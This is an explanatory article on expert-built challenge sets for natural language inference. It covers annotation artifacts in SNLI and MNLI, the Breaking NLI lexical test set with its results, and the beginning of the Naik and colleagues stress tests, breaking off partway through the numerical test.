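# Expert-built challenge sets for natural language inference models

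## Natural language inference and why high test scores were doubted

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, or "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. The task also has an older name, recognizing textual entailment, which researchers used for a series of shared competitions starting in the mid-2000s.

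If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled neutral because it may or may not be true, since the dogs could be adults or there could be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise because a dog cannot run and sit at once.

Researchers took up natural language inference because it tests the understanding of sentences fairly directly. A translation system has to understand its input and also produce fluent text, while an inference system only has to choose a label. To choose reliably, it must handle negation, quantifiers, tense, pronouns and word meanings, so high accuracy looked like evidence of language understanding. In 2018 and 2019, several groups tested this by building challenge sets, which isolate a chosen phenomenon or suspected weakness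 instead of sampling ordinary data. These sets are expert-built in the sense that researchers wrote the examples, or the rules and templates that generate them, even where crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) checked the labels. Most of the sets respond to a flaw found in two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

### SNLI and MNLI

The early competition datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs and was about a hundred times larger than any comparable collection. Nearly all its premises are captions that earlier crowdworkers had written for photographs on Flickr. About 2,500 new workers saw these captions without the photographs and wrote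 three more for each: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The three sentences about the dogs come from the instructions these workers read.

Workers were told to use the caption and "what you know about the world". Entailment in SNLI therefore means what a sensible reader would conclude, a looser standard than logical proof. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all of the test data, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the original one. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed in 58%.

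The labels depend on whether the two sentences in a pair are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat that sank, one placing the sinking in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe one event, but neutral if they may describe two. Each policy causes problems in some cases. If the sentences may describe different events, hardly anything except sweeping universal statements can contradict anything else. But under the same-event assumption, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since no single event fits both. SNLI adopts the assumption and uses photographs to keep it reasonable. Both sentences have to be captions for the same scene, and a worker who reads about a dog lying in the grass can safely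 assume the photo has one prominent dog.

The older competition datasets made no such assumption, so the same sentences can have different labels in different collections. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* that "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi" are a contradiction under SNLI's rule but neutral under the older one. Any later test that swaps one place, number or object for another and labels the pair a contradiction relies on SNLI's rule.

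Captions use a narrow range of English because they describe visible scenes and seldom mention beliefs, obligations or the order of events. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI) to widen that range. It has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training, and draws its premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations and travel guides. Only five genres appear in the training data. The test data has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five, so that researchers can test how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

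The procedure otherwise followed SNLI's, with a worker reading a premise and writing one sentence for each label. No photograph tied the two sentences to one scene, so Williams and colleagues expected trouble over whether the sentences should be read as describing the same event. After piloting the instructions, they found little. Individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% in SNLI, which suggests that workers settled on one reading of the task even for abstract prose.

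### The models

The challenge sets of 2018 and 2019 mostly tested models from a few families, which differ in how much of a sentence's structure they can use.

The simplest model is the Decomposable Attention model, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. It represents each word as a list of numbers, aligns each word of one sentence with the most similar words of the other, compares the aligned pieces and adds up the results. In its basic form it does not use word order, yet it reached 86.3% on the SNLI test set, matching the best earlier model with about a ninth of its parameters.

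Recurrent networks process a sentence word by word, carrying information forward. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) presents the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which runs such a network over each sentence in both directions and then aligns the two sentences. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) presents InferSent, which uses a similar network but compresses each sentence into a single vector before comparing them. ESIM scored 88.0% on SNLI, and InferSent scored 84.5%.

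*A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues, 2016) introduced SPINN, which follows grammar more closely. SPINN builds its representation of a sentence phrase by phrase along a parse tree, a diagram of which words belong together.

The latest of these models, BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is a transformer, a network that relates all the words of its input to one another at once. Its developers at Google first trained it on some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, chiefly to fill in masked words. They then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on data for a particular task. The larger version reached 86.7% on matched MNLI and 85.9% on mismatched, compared with about 72% on both for ESIM.

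Glockner and colleagues estimated human performance on the SNLI test set at 87.7%. By test score, the best models had caught up with people before BERT existed.

### Predicting the label without the premise

Early in 2018, two groups independently trained classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. If the label depends on the relation between the two sentences, such a classifier should do little better than the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label and is right about a third of the time.

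Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent with the premise removed. Their accuracies, in percent, came out close together:

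| Data | Study | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, test | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| SNLI, test | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI matched, test | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| MNLI mismatched, test | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3 | 35.2 |
| MNLI matched, development | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| MNLI mismatched, development | Poliak and colleagues | 55.2 | 35.2 |

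A program can find the right answer for two thirds of SNLI examples and more than half of MNLI examples without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns that make this possible "annotation artifacts". These are traces of how people wrote the data, and they let a program predict the label without the reasoning that the task is supposed to require.

People who write hundreds of these sentences for pay are likely to take shortcuts, and the quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it or say that the people in it are asleep. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word, the share of its occurrences that fall under each label. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Hypotheses containing "cat" also tend to be contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs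 show dogs. Neutral hypotheses tend to add an adjective or a purpose that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, and they are longer, with a median of nine words. Entailed hypotheses replace a specific word with a general one ("animal", "instrument", "outdoors"), and 60% of them have seven words or fewer. Some of this may come from the worked example in the instructions, where "Two dogs" became "animals outdoors" and the neutral sentence added "to catch a stick".

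MNLI's greater variety weakened the cues but did not remove them. Williams and colleagues themselves reported that 48% of development pairs containing a negation were contradictions, compared with the third expected from an even split. Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not help either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI correctly labeled 72% of SNLI's own evaluation pairs and 88% of pairs written by GPT-4.

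A hypothesis-only model can also succeed for reasons other than bad data. The one Poliak and colleagues tested beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. On one of the six, which consists of automatically generated statements about the participants in an event, it reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, higher than any published result for models that used both sentences. Much of that success seems to come from ordinary knowledge about words. "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" is not, whatever the premise. The SNLI cues are different, because nothing about the world makes a sentence false for containing "Nobody".

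Full models, which do receive the premise, might not depend on artifacts even when the data contains them. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting each test set into an Easy part, which their premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and a Hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. They then retrained three strong models on the ordinary training data. On SNLI, Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% on the Easy part and 69.4% on the Hard part, while ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. The gaps were wider on matched MNLI, where Decomposable Attention scored 85.3% and 55.8%, and ESIM scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

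These figures make heavy reliance on artifacts likely, but other explanations are possible. The models scored near 70% on examples where the hypothesis alone had misled a classifier. That is about double what guessing among three labels would give, so they were plainly using the premise as well. Pairs that defeat a simple classifier may also be harder, or more doubtfully labelled, for reasons unrelated to artifacts. The split also doesn't produce a test set free of artifacts. Deleting every contradiction containing "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue against contradiction.

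### Shortcuts, and what a challenge set adds

A standard test set consists of held-out examples from the same source as the training data. It reveals when a model has only memorised its training examples, but not when the model has learned a rule that works for that source and is wrong in general.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut and illustrate it with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Three rules fit the original data equally well (shape, position,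 and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and it would have been impossible to distinguish them using more pictures from the same source.

A rough calculation from SNLI shows how little a shortcut can lower a model's test score. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that already occur in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. In a test set of 3,000 pairs, with a thousand per label, that makes about 88 entailed pairs and 4 others. A model that answers "entailment" for every such pair, regardless of what the words mean together, gets 88 of the 92 right. The four errors lower its accuracy on the full test set by 0.13 percentage points. In general, if a shortcut and the valid rule give different answers on some fraction of the data, their accuracies can differ by at most that fraction. The same limit applies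 during training. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, note that when a heuristic usually gives the correct label, the training loss does little to push a model to learn anything better.

Error analyses in papers that reported good scores had already shown problems. All the models that Bowman and colleagues examined in 2015 misclassified the pair "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and "A soup bowl prepares a woman". They also all judged that a caption about a dog biting a man entailed "A man bit a dog". A year later, Parikh and colleagues reported that both versions of their model and two rival systems labelled "A band playing with fans watching" as entailing "A band watches the fans play". Such pairs were too rare in the test data to change the overall scores noticeably.

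The designer of a challenge set picks a phenomenon or a suspected shortcut, then writes or generates hundreds or thousands of pairs on which the shortcut and the valid inference lead to different labels. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) argued that the many easy examples in ordinary test sets hide how much difficult reasoning a model can do, and proposed a separate score for each phenomenon. Separate scores make a failure easier to interpret than a lower overall average does. For instance, a model that equates "not" with contradiction, an example from McCoy and colleagues, might lose a point or two on MNLI, where "not" often does signal contradiction, but it would get every pair wrong on a set of entailed and neutral pairs that all contain "not".

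## Replacing one word: the Breaking NLI test set

A simple way to isolate one phenomenon is to change a single word in a sentence. Glockner and colleagues did this to build Breaking NLI, a test set of 8,193 sentence pairs for lexical inference, meaning inference that depends only on how two words relate. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" differ only in the instrument, and anyone who knows that a saxophone is not an electric guitar can label the pair.

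Older inference systems looked up such relations in WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words to their synonyms, opposites, and more general or more specific terms. Most neural networks used only word embeddings, lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words appear, and still reached high accuracy on SNLI. The one neural model that used WordNet gained only 0.6 points on SNLI. Glockner and colleagues saw three possible explanations. Neural networks might not need the database, they might have learned the same facts from half a million training pairs, or the SNLI test might hardly require those facts. A test made entirely of word relations could show whether the third explanation was right.

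### Construction

Each premise is a sentence from SNLI's training data, so models trained on SNLI had already seen it. Glockner and colleagues made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise, occasionally using a short phrase such as "electric guitar" and adjusting articles and prepositions to fit. A synonym or a more general word should produce an entailment. An opposite should produce a contradiction, and so should a co-hyponym (another member of the same category) if the two words exclude each other. They did not set out to create neutral pairs, but a few arose, such as "A couple drinking wine" followed by "A couple drinking champagne".

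Every replacement word had a pre-trained embedding and occurred in the SNLI training data, from once ("Portugal") to 248,051 times ("man"), with a median of about 150. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore can't explain a failure on this set. A model might instead fail because it hasn't learned the relation between two words that appeared separately in training.

The words fall into 14 categories, such as colors, countries, drinks and planets. Most came from websites for people learning English. WordNet supplied only one category, a second group of antonyms with 706 pairs, or 9% of the set. Later papers sometimes misdescribe the source, as when Chien and Kalita (2019) write in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* that the replacements are "based on WordNet". The source matters because Glockner and colleagues also built a rule-based system on WordNet and tested it on these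 pairs. If WordNet had supplied all the pairs, a high score for that system would have been close to circular.

Automatic replacement can produce nonsense. Changing "Jordan" to "Syria" works in a sentence about the country but not in one about Michael Jordan. The researchers discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. For countries and nationalities, they also chose places with a geographical or cultural connection, such as Japan and China or Argentina and Spain.

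Three crowdworkers then checked each remaining pair by answering three yes/no questions:

1. Do the sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

A pair was removed if any annotator answered "yes" to the third question. For the remaining pairs, "no" to the first question meant contradiction. If the answer was "yes", the second question separated neutral pairs, which add information, from entailments, which don't. Each pair received the majority label, giving 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on the SNLI test set, so people find these pairs easier.

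### The WordNet baseline and KIM

The rule-based system, called the WordNet baseline, ignores everything in the two sentences except the original word and its replacement. It applies these rules:

- **Entailment** if the words are synonyms or the replacement is more general.
- **Neutral** if the replacement is more specific.
- **Contradiction** if the words are antonyms, or if they share a more general term no more than two steps up the hierarchy.
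- **Other** if WordNet records none of these relations. This always counts as an error.

For the couple drinking wine, the system looks up "wine" and "champagne". Champagne is a kind of wine, so the replacement is more specific and the answer is "neutral", which is correct. Swapping the two sentences makes the replacement the more general word and changes the answer to "entailment". If a premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis a wolf, the answer is "contradiction", because WordNet places both directly under "canid".

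The neural model with access to WordNet is the Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM), which Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017) presented in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*. KIM is ESIM with five extra numbers for each pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word. Three of them indicate whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms. The other two measure how far one word lies above or below the other in the hierarchy. A term *n* steps up scores 1 − *n*/8, so "canid" scores 0.875 for "dog" and "carnivore" scores 0.75. These numbers make the network more likely to align related words. The network also uses them when it compares aligned words and when it produces the final summary of the sentence pair.

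KIM learns from the training data what each relation between words implies, and it can then apply this to words it has never seen together. Chen and colleagues did not program in a rule that co-hyponyms contradict each other. In one SNLI test pair, the premise is "An African person standing in a wheat field" and the hypothesis is "A person standing in a corn field". ESIM labeled the pair an entailment. KIM, which was given the information that wheat and corn are both cereals, labeled it a contradiction.

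This knowledge helped most when training data was scarce. With about 4,000 SNLI training examples, it raised accuracy on SNLI from 62.4% to 72.6%. With all the training data, it raised accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.6%.

### Results

Glockner and colleagues tested three neural models that had no access to WordNet: Decomposable Attention, ESIM and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder. The last of these, like InferSent, compresses each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two. The researchers trained each model on SNLI alone, on SNLI plus MNLI, and on SNLI plus SciTail, which has 27,026 pairs drawn from science exams. The table gives accuracy in percent.

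| System | Training data | SNLI test | Breaking NLI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7 | 51.9 | −32.8 |
| | SNLI + MNLI | 84.9 | 65.8 | −19.1 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0 | 49.0 | −36.0 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9 | 65.6 | −22.3 |
| | SNLI + MNLI | 86.3 | 74.9 | −11.4 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 88.3 | 67.7 | −20.6 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0 | 62.2 | −23.8 |
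| | SNLI + MNLI | 84.6 | 68.2 | −16.4 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0 | 60.1 | −24.9 |
| KIM | SNLI | 88.6 | 83.5 | −5.1 |
| WordNet baseline | none | – | 85.8 | – |
| Human estimate | – | 87.7 | 94.1 | +6.4 |

Glockner and colleagues summarize the drops in accuracy as 11 to 33 points, although Decomposable Attention lost 36 when they added SciTail to its training data. Adding MNLI helped every model, while adding SciTail helped only ESIM, by two points. They attribute this to differences between the datasets. It seems especially relevant that SciTail has only entailment and neutral pairs, and so no examples of what makes two words contradict each other.

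With WordNet features, KIM scored less than a point higher than ESIM on SNLI but about 18 points higher on Breaking NLI. The network could evidently use the knowledge, and ESIM had not learned it from the training data. The gain on SNLI was probably small because its test set rarely requires that knowledge.

### Which words caused the errors

Accuracy differed greatly between categories. These are the percentages for models trained on SNLI, along with the WordNet baseline:

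| Category | Pairs | Example | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM | WordNet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 894 | happy, joyful | 97.5 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |
| Colors | 699 | red, blue | 85.0 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Instruments | 65 | harmonica, harp | 96.9 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 67.7 |
| Materials | 397 | stone, glass | 65.2 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| Cardinals | 759 | five, seven | 53.5 | 75.5 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
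| Antonyms (WordNet) | 706 | sitting, standing | 55.1 | 74.6 | 78.8 | 94.5 |
| Antonyms | 1,147 | loves, dislikes | 41.6 | 70.4 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Rooms | 595 | kitchen, bathroom | 59.2 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Drinks | 731 | lemonade, beer | 52.9 | 63.7 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Nationalities | 755 | Greek, Italian | 37.5 | 35.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Vegetables | 109 | tomato, potato | 43.1 | 31.2 | 79.8 | 86.2 |
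| Countries | 613 | Mexico, Peru | 15.2 | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Ordinals | 663 | fifth, 16th | 2.1 | 21.0 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets | 60 | Mars, Venus | 31.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

ESIM labeled 96% of the color pairs correctly but only 2 of the 60 planet pairs. Captions often mention colors but rarely planets. The near-perfect scores on synonyms are probably less impressive than they look. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models labeled those pairs "entailment" because the sentences were almost identical, without recognizing the synonyms, so the researchers based their further analysis on the contradictions.

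They first grouped Decomposable Attention's results by the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings. Cosine similarity has a maximum of 1, when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

| Similarity of the two words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 46.2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 42.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 29.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20.2 |

This is probably because embeddings are based on the contexts words appear in. "Fifth" and "sixth" appear in the same contexts, as do "happy" and "joyful", so the words in each pair get similar vectors even though the first pair conflicts in meaning and the second agrees. Decomposable Attention also keeps its embeddings fixed during training, so training can't move "fifth" and "sixth" apart.

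ESIM does adjust its embeddings. For ESIM, the researchers counted how many training contradictions had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with the same word pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.2 |
| 1–4 | 70.6 |
| 5–9 | 91.4 |
| 10–49 | 92.1 |
| 50–99 | 97.5 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

Some of this rise may have other causes, because word pairs that are common in training also come from different categories than rare ones. But the pattern fits a model that learns contradictions largely pair by pair. Five to nine examples seem to be enough for most pairs, but twenty vegetables can form 380 ordered pairs, and no collection of captions is likely to include several contradictions for each. A person who knows that tomatoes and potatoes are different vegetables doesn't need to see sentences that contrast them.

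### A set that is 87% contradictions

A program that always answered "contradiction" would get 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs right, or 87.4%. Every system in Glockner and colleagues' results scored lower, including KIM and the WordNet baseline. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of lexical knowledge, because a model could raise it just by answering "contradiction" more often.

The low scores are still informative because the models' errors were in the opposite direction. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports separate results for each label, using models trained on SNLI. The overall column and the averages below are calculated from those results.

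| System | Entailments correct (%) | Contradictions correct (%) | Average of the two | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 87 |
| ESIM | 99.4 | 46.6 | 73.0 | 53 |
| GPT | 84.9 | 72.6 | 78.8 | 74 |
| KIM | 97.3 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 81 |
| BERT | 98.0 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 93 |

ESIM found almost every entailment and missed more than half of the contradictions. Only 22.6% of the pairs it labeled "entailment" really were entailments, which implies that it gave that label to at least 85% of the contradictions it missed. It treated near-identical sentences as saying the same thing unless it had learned that the two words conflict. Averaging the two labels puts KIM well ahead of the constant answer, as it should be. (This ESIM run scored about 53% overall, while Glockner and colleagues' run scored 65.6%, so a gap of a few points between two models on this set may mean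 little.)

Glockner and colleagues knew about the imbalance and warned in a footnote that the set can't be used for training or as a main evaluation. They recommended using it alongside the SNLI test set, where a model that always answers "contradiction" would score only about 33%. A model trained on the set could learn that a one-word difference means contradiction.

Li and colleagues checked all 982 entailment pairs and found that only 32 were one-way entailments, in which the hypothesis follows from the premise but not the reverse. The other 950 were paraphrases. The set therefore barely tests whether a model knows that dogs are animals but that animals need not be dogs. To test this, Li and colleagues swapped premise and hypothesis in the 32 pairs, which should make a competent model stop answering "entailment". BERT's rate of "entailment" answers fell by 97 percentage points and KIM's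 by 78, but ESIM's fell by only 25. The differences between models are large, but they are based on very few pairs.

### Labels that depend on the same-event assumption

A man can hold a saxophone and an electric guitar at once, so the pair is a contradiction only if we apply SNLI's same-event rule and expect a caption to mention whatever is most prominent. Many of the contradictions between drinks, vegetables, instruments and countries rely on the same reasoning, and a careful reader could call them neutral under the older convention.

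Some labels are doubtful even with the assumption. Li and colleagues point to a premise about a woman at an outdoor market, surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". Replacing "tomatoes" with "carrots" gave a pair labeled neutral, while replacing it with "pumpkins" gave one labeled contradiction. Neutral looks right for both, since the many other things could include either vegetable. The crowdworkers also agreed less on contradictions than SNLI's annotators had, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.61 compared with 0.77. They agreed more on entailments, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.69.

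These problems don't account for most of the failures. The models had trained on SNLI, whose labels follow the same rule. More importantly, the dispute is about whether such pairs are contradictory or neutral, and ESIM mostly answered "entailment", which is wrong under any convention because holding a saxophone doesn't imply holding an electric guitar.

The assumption matters more for a system that never trained on SNLI. A language model given only a dictionary definition of entailment might reasonably answer "neutral" to the saxophone pair, which counts as an error on this test set.

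### Later models

Other models without WordNet did about as well as ESIM. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, tested InferSent and their own multi-layer variant of it, which scored 65.6% and 65.1%. InferSent's total is identical to ESIM's, but models with equal totals on this set can have different gaps in knowledge. InferSent got 75% of the planet pairs and 77% of the country pairs right, while ESIM got 3% and 25%. On cardinal numbers InferSent scored 49% to ESIM's 76%, and on ordinals it scored only 7%.

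KIM's advantage was narrow. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) found that KIM also generalized poorly when trained on one inference dataset and tested on another. BERT generalized much better than the other models between SNLI and MNLI.

BERT also largely solved Breaking NLI. Chien and Kalita fine-tuned it on MNLI and measured 92.2% for the smaller version and 94.2% for the larger. MT-DNN, a version of BERT further trained on several language tasks at once, reached 94.8%. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reports 94.3% for the smaller BERT trained on SNLI and 95.8% after adding MNLI, compared with 68.7% for ESIM. The BERT scores are close to or slightly above the human estimate. A preference for "contradiction" can't account for them, because always giving that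 answer would score only 87.4%, and BERT got 98% of the entailments right in Li and colleagues' test.

The improvement most plausibly comes from the text BERT processed before fine-tuning. BERT and ESIM were trained on the same SNLI pairs, but BERT had also trained on billions of words in which "Mexico" and "Peru" appear as separate places. Li and colleagues found that BERT correctly handled a change from "sun-lit" to "moon-lit", a pair missing from WordNet. KIM tended to do better where WordNet did list the relation, as when "inside" became "outside" in a sentence about people at a cafe. But pre-training did not guarantee high accuracy. OpenAI's first GPT model, also pre-trained on large amounts of text, missed more than a quarter of the contradictions, and the BERT model that got 93% of them here scored only 56% on the antonym stress test by Naik and colleagues.

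Richardson and colleagues took BERT's score as a sign that the field needed harder tests, and researchers have since largely moved on to other test sets. *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tested the robustness of language models on HANS, the GLUE diagnostic set and two other collections, but not on Breaking NLI. Recent high scores on Breaking NLI also require careful interpretation. The model card for tasksource's *ModernBERT base nli*, a small BERT-style model, lists 99% accuracy, but the model's training data included Breaking NLI, which Glockner and colleagues had advised against using for training.

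Recent work on lexical inference concentrates on verbs, whose implications shift with context. *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) gives the example of "run". A person who runs a company leads it, but a computer that runs an operating system executes it. A table of word pairs can't settle such cases. The paper's best system, built on BERT's successor RoBERTa, found 70% of the valid inferences in one test set of this kind, and 85% of the inferences it accepted were valid.

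Larger models still used a shortcut on that test set. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, noticed that in entailed pairs the hypothesis usually has the more common verb. This is because general words tend to be more frequent than specific ones. Whispering to someone entails talking to them, for example, and "talk" is more common than "whisper". They split the test pairs by whether verb frequency alone would give the right answer. LLaMA-3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 84.3 out of 100 on the pairs where it would and 70.6 on the rest. Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap in all four models they tested, from 12 points to 23 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.

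Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, also use a new form of KIM's approach. They sort word relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, into those compatible with entailment, such as "dog" to "animal", and those incompatible with it, such as "dog" to "cat". They then add the relations to a language model's prompt. Accuracy rose by more than 10% for some models, with the clearest gains on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

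## Stress tests for negation, word overlap, length, antonyms, numbers and spelling

Naik and colleagues started from a model's mistakes, whereas Glockner and colleagues had started from one kind of knowledge and built a test for it. Naik and colleagues collected MNLI pairs that a strong model had labeled incorrectly, sorted them by apparent cause, and built a separate test set for each cause they could reproduce with a program. They called these sets stress tests, after the engineering practice of running a system beyond its normal load to see where it fails. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in inference data and models, credits them with introducing the term.

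Other researchers had fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding a distracting sentence to a passage. Naik and colleagues saw three problems with doing this in natural language inference. The added sentence can change the relation between premise and hypothesis, so the original label may be wrong. A drop in accuracy doesn't show which ability the model lacks. The premise and hypothesis are also usually one sentence each, and adding a sentence would change that format. They therefore needed changes that left the correct label known and isolated one phenomenon at a time.

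### The error analysis

The researchers examined an encoder by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, which was the best single system in a 2017 competition on MNLI and is closely related to the Residual-Stacked-Encoder that Glockner and colleagues tested. They sampled 100 of its errors from the matched development data and 100 from the mismatched data. The table gives the percentage of errors they assigned to each cause (the published matched figures add up to 101).

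| Apparent cause | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29 | 28 |
| Negation | 13 | 12 |
| Real-world knowledge | 12 | 14 |
| Ambiguity | 6 | 8 |
| Antonyms | 5 | 4 |
| Numerical reasoning | 4 | 4 |
| Length mismatch | 3 | 6 |
| Grammar and spelling | 3 | 4 |
| No obvious cause | 26 | 20 |

The word-overlap category combines two opposite errors. The model sometimes answered "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis shared many words but the hypothesis didn't follow, and sometimes answered "neutral" when they shared very few words but the hypothesis did follow.

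In a typical negation error, the premise was about dwindling enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of *The Lion King*. The hypothesis that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended" follows from this, but the model answered "contradiction". In an antonym error, the model answered "entailment" for the premise "'Have her show it,' said Thorn" and the hypothesis "Thorn told her to hide it".

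These causes are the researchers' interpretations of the errors. The researchers did not test these interpretations, for instance by removing the "no" from a sentence to see whether the model's answer changed. Several categories are also based on only three to six examples each, and at least a fifth of the errors had no visible explanation. In one of these, the model labeled "Jon decided to try a new approach" a contradiction of a premise in which Jon says "We're going to try something different this morning".

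The six stress tests address the causes of a little over half of the errors. Naik and colleagues left out real-world knowledge because a large set would need human writers, and ambiguity because no model can reasonably be expected to resolve it. They kept only spelling from the grammar category.

### How the six tests are built

The antonym and number tests, which Naik and colleagues call competence tests, measure whether a model has a particular ability. Three distraction tests (word overlap, negation and length mismatch) measure whether irrelevant words mislead the model, and a noise test measures whether misspellings do.

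For the antonym test, a program took each premise and hypothesis in MNLI's development data and used the Lesk algorithm to identify the meaning of each noun and adjective. The algorithm picks the dictionary sense whose definition best fits the surrounding words. The program then replaced one noun or adjective with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis, as in "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" and "The Joint Venture had justified itself by success". This produced 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs, all labeled "contradiction".

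The contradiction label is sometimes wrong. Replacing "yes" with "no" at the end of "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" doesn't produce a contradiction, and the algorithm can choose the wrong sense of a word. Three annotators checked 100 pairs. A majority accepted the contradiction label for 86% of the pairs and judged 87% grammatical.

MNLI contains few quantities, so the premises for the numerical test came from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with worked solutions. Naik and colleagues discarded problems whose solutions ran to more than three sentences or had no numerical answer. They split the rest into sentences and kept those containing both a number and a named person, place or organization. About 2,500 premises remained, including "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Three rules turned each premise into pairs:

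- For an entailment, change a number and put "less than" or "more than" before it so that the statement stays true. Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement.
- For a contradiction, either change a number (Tim has 750 pounds) or keep it and add a comparison (Tim has more than 350 pounds).
- For a neutral pair, swap the two sentences of an entailed pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

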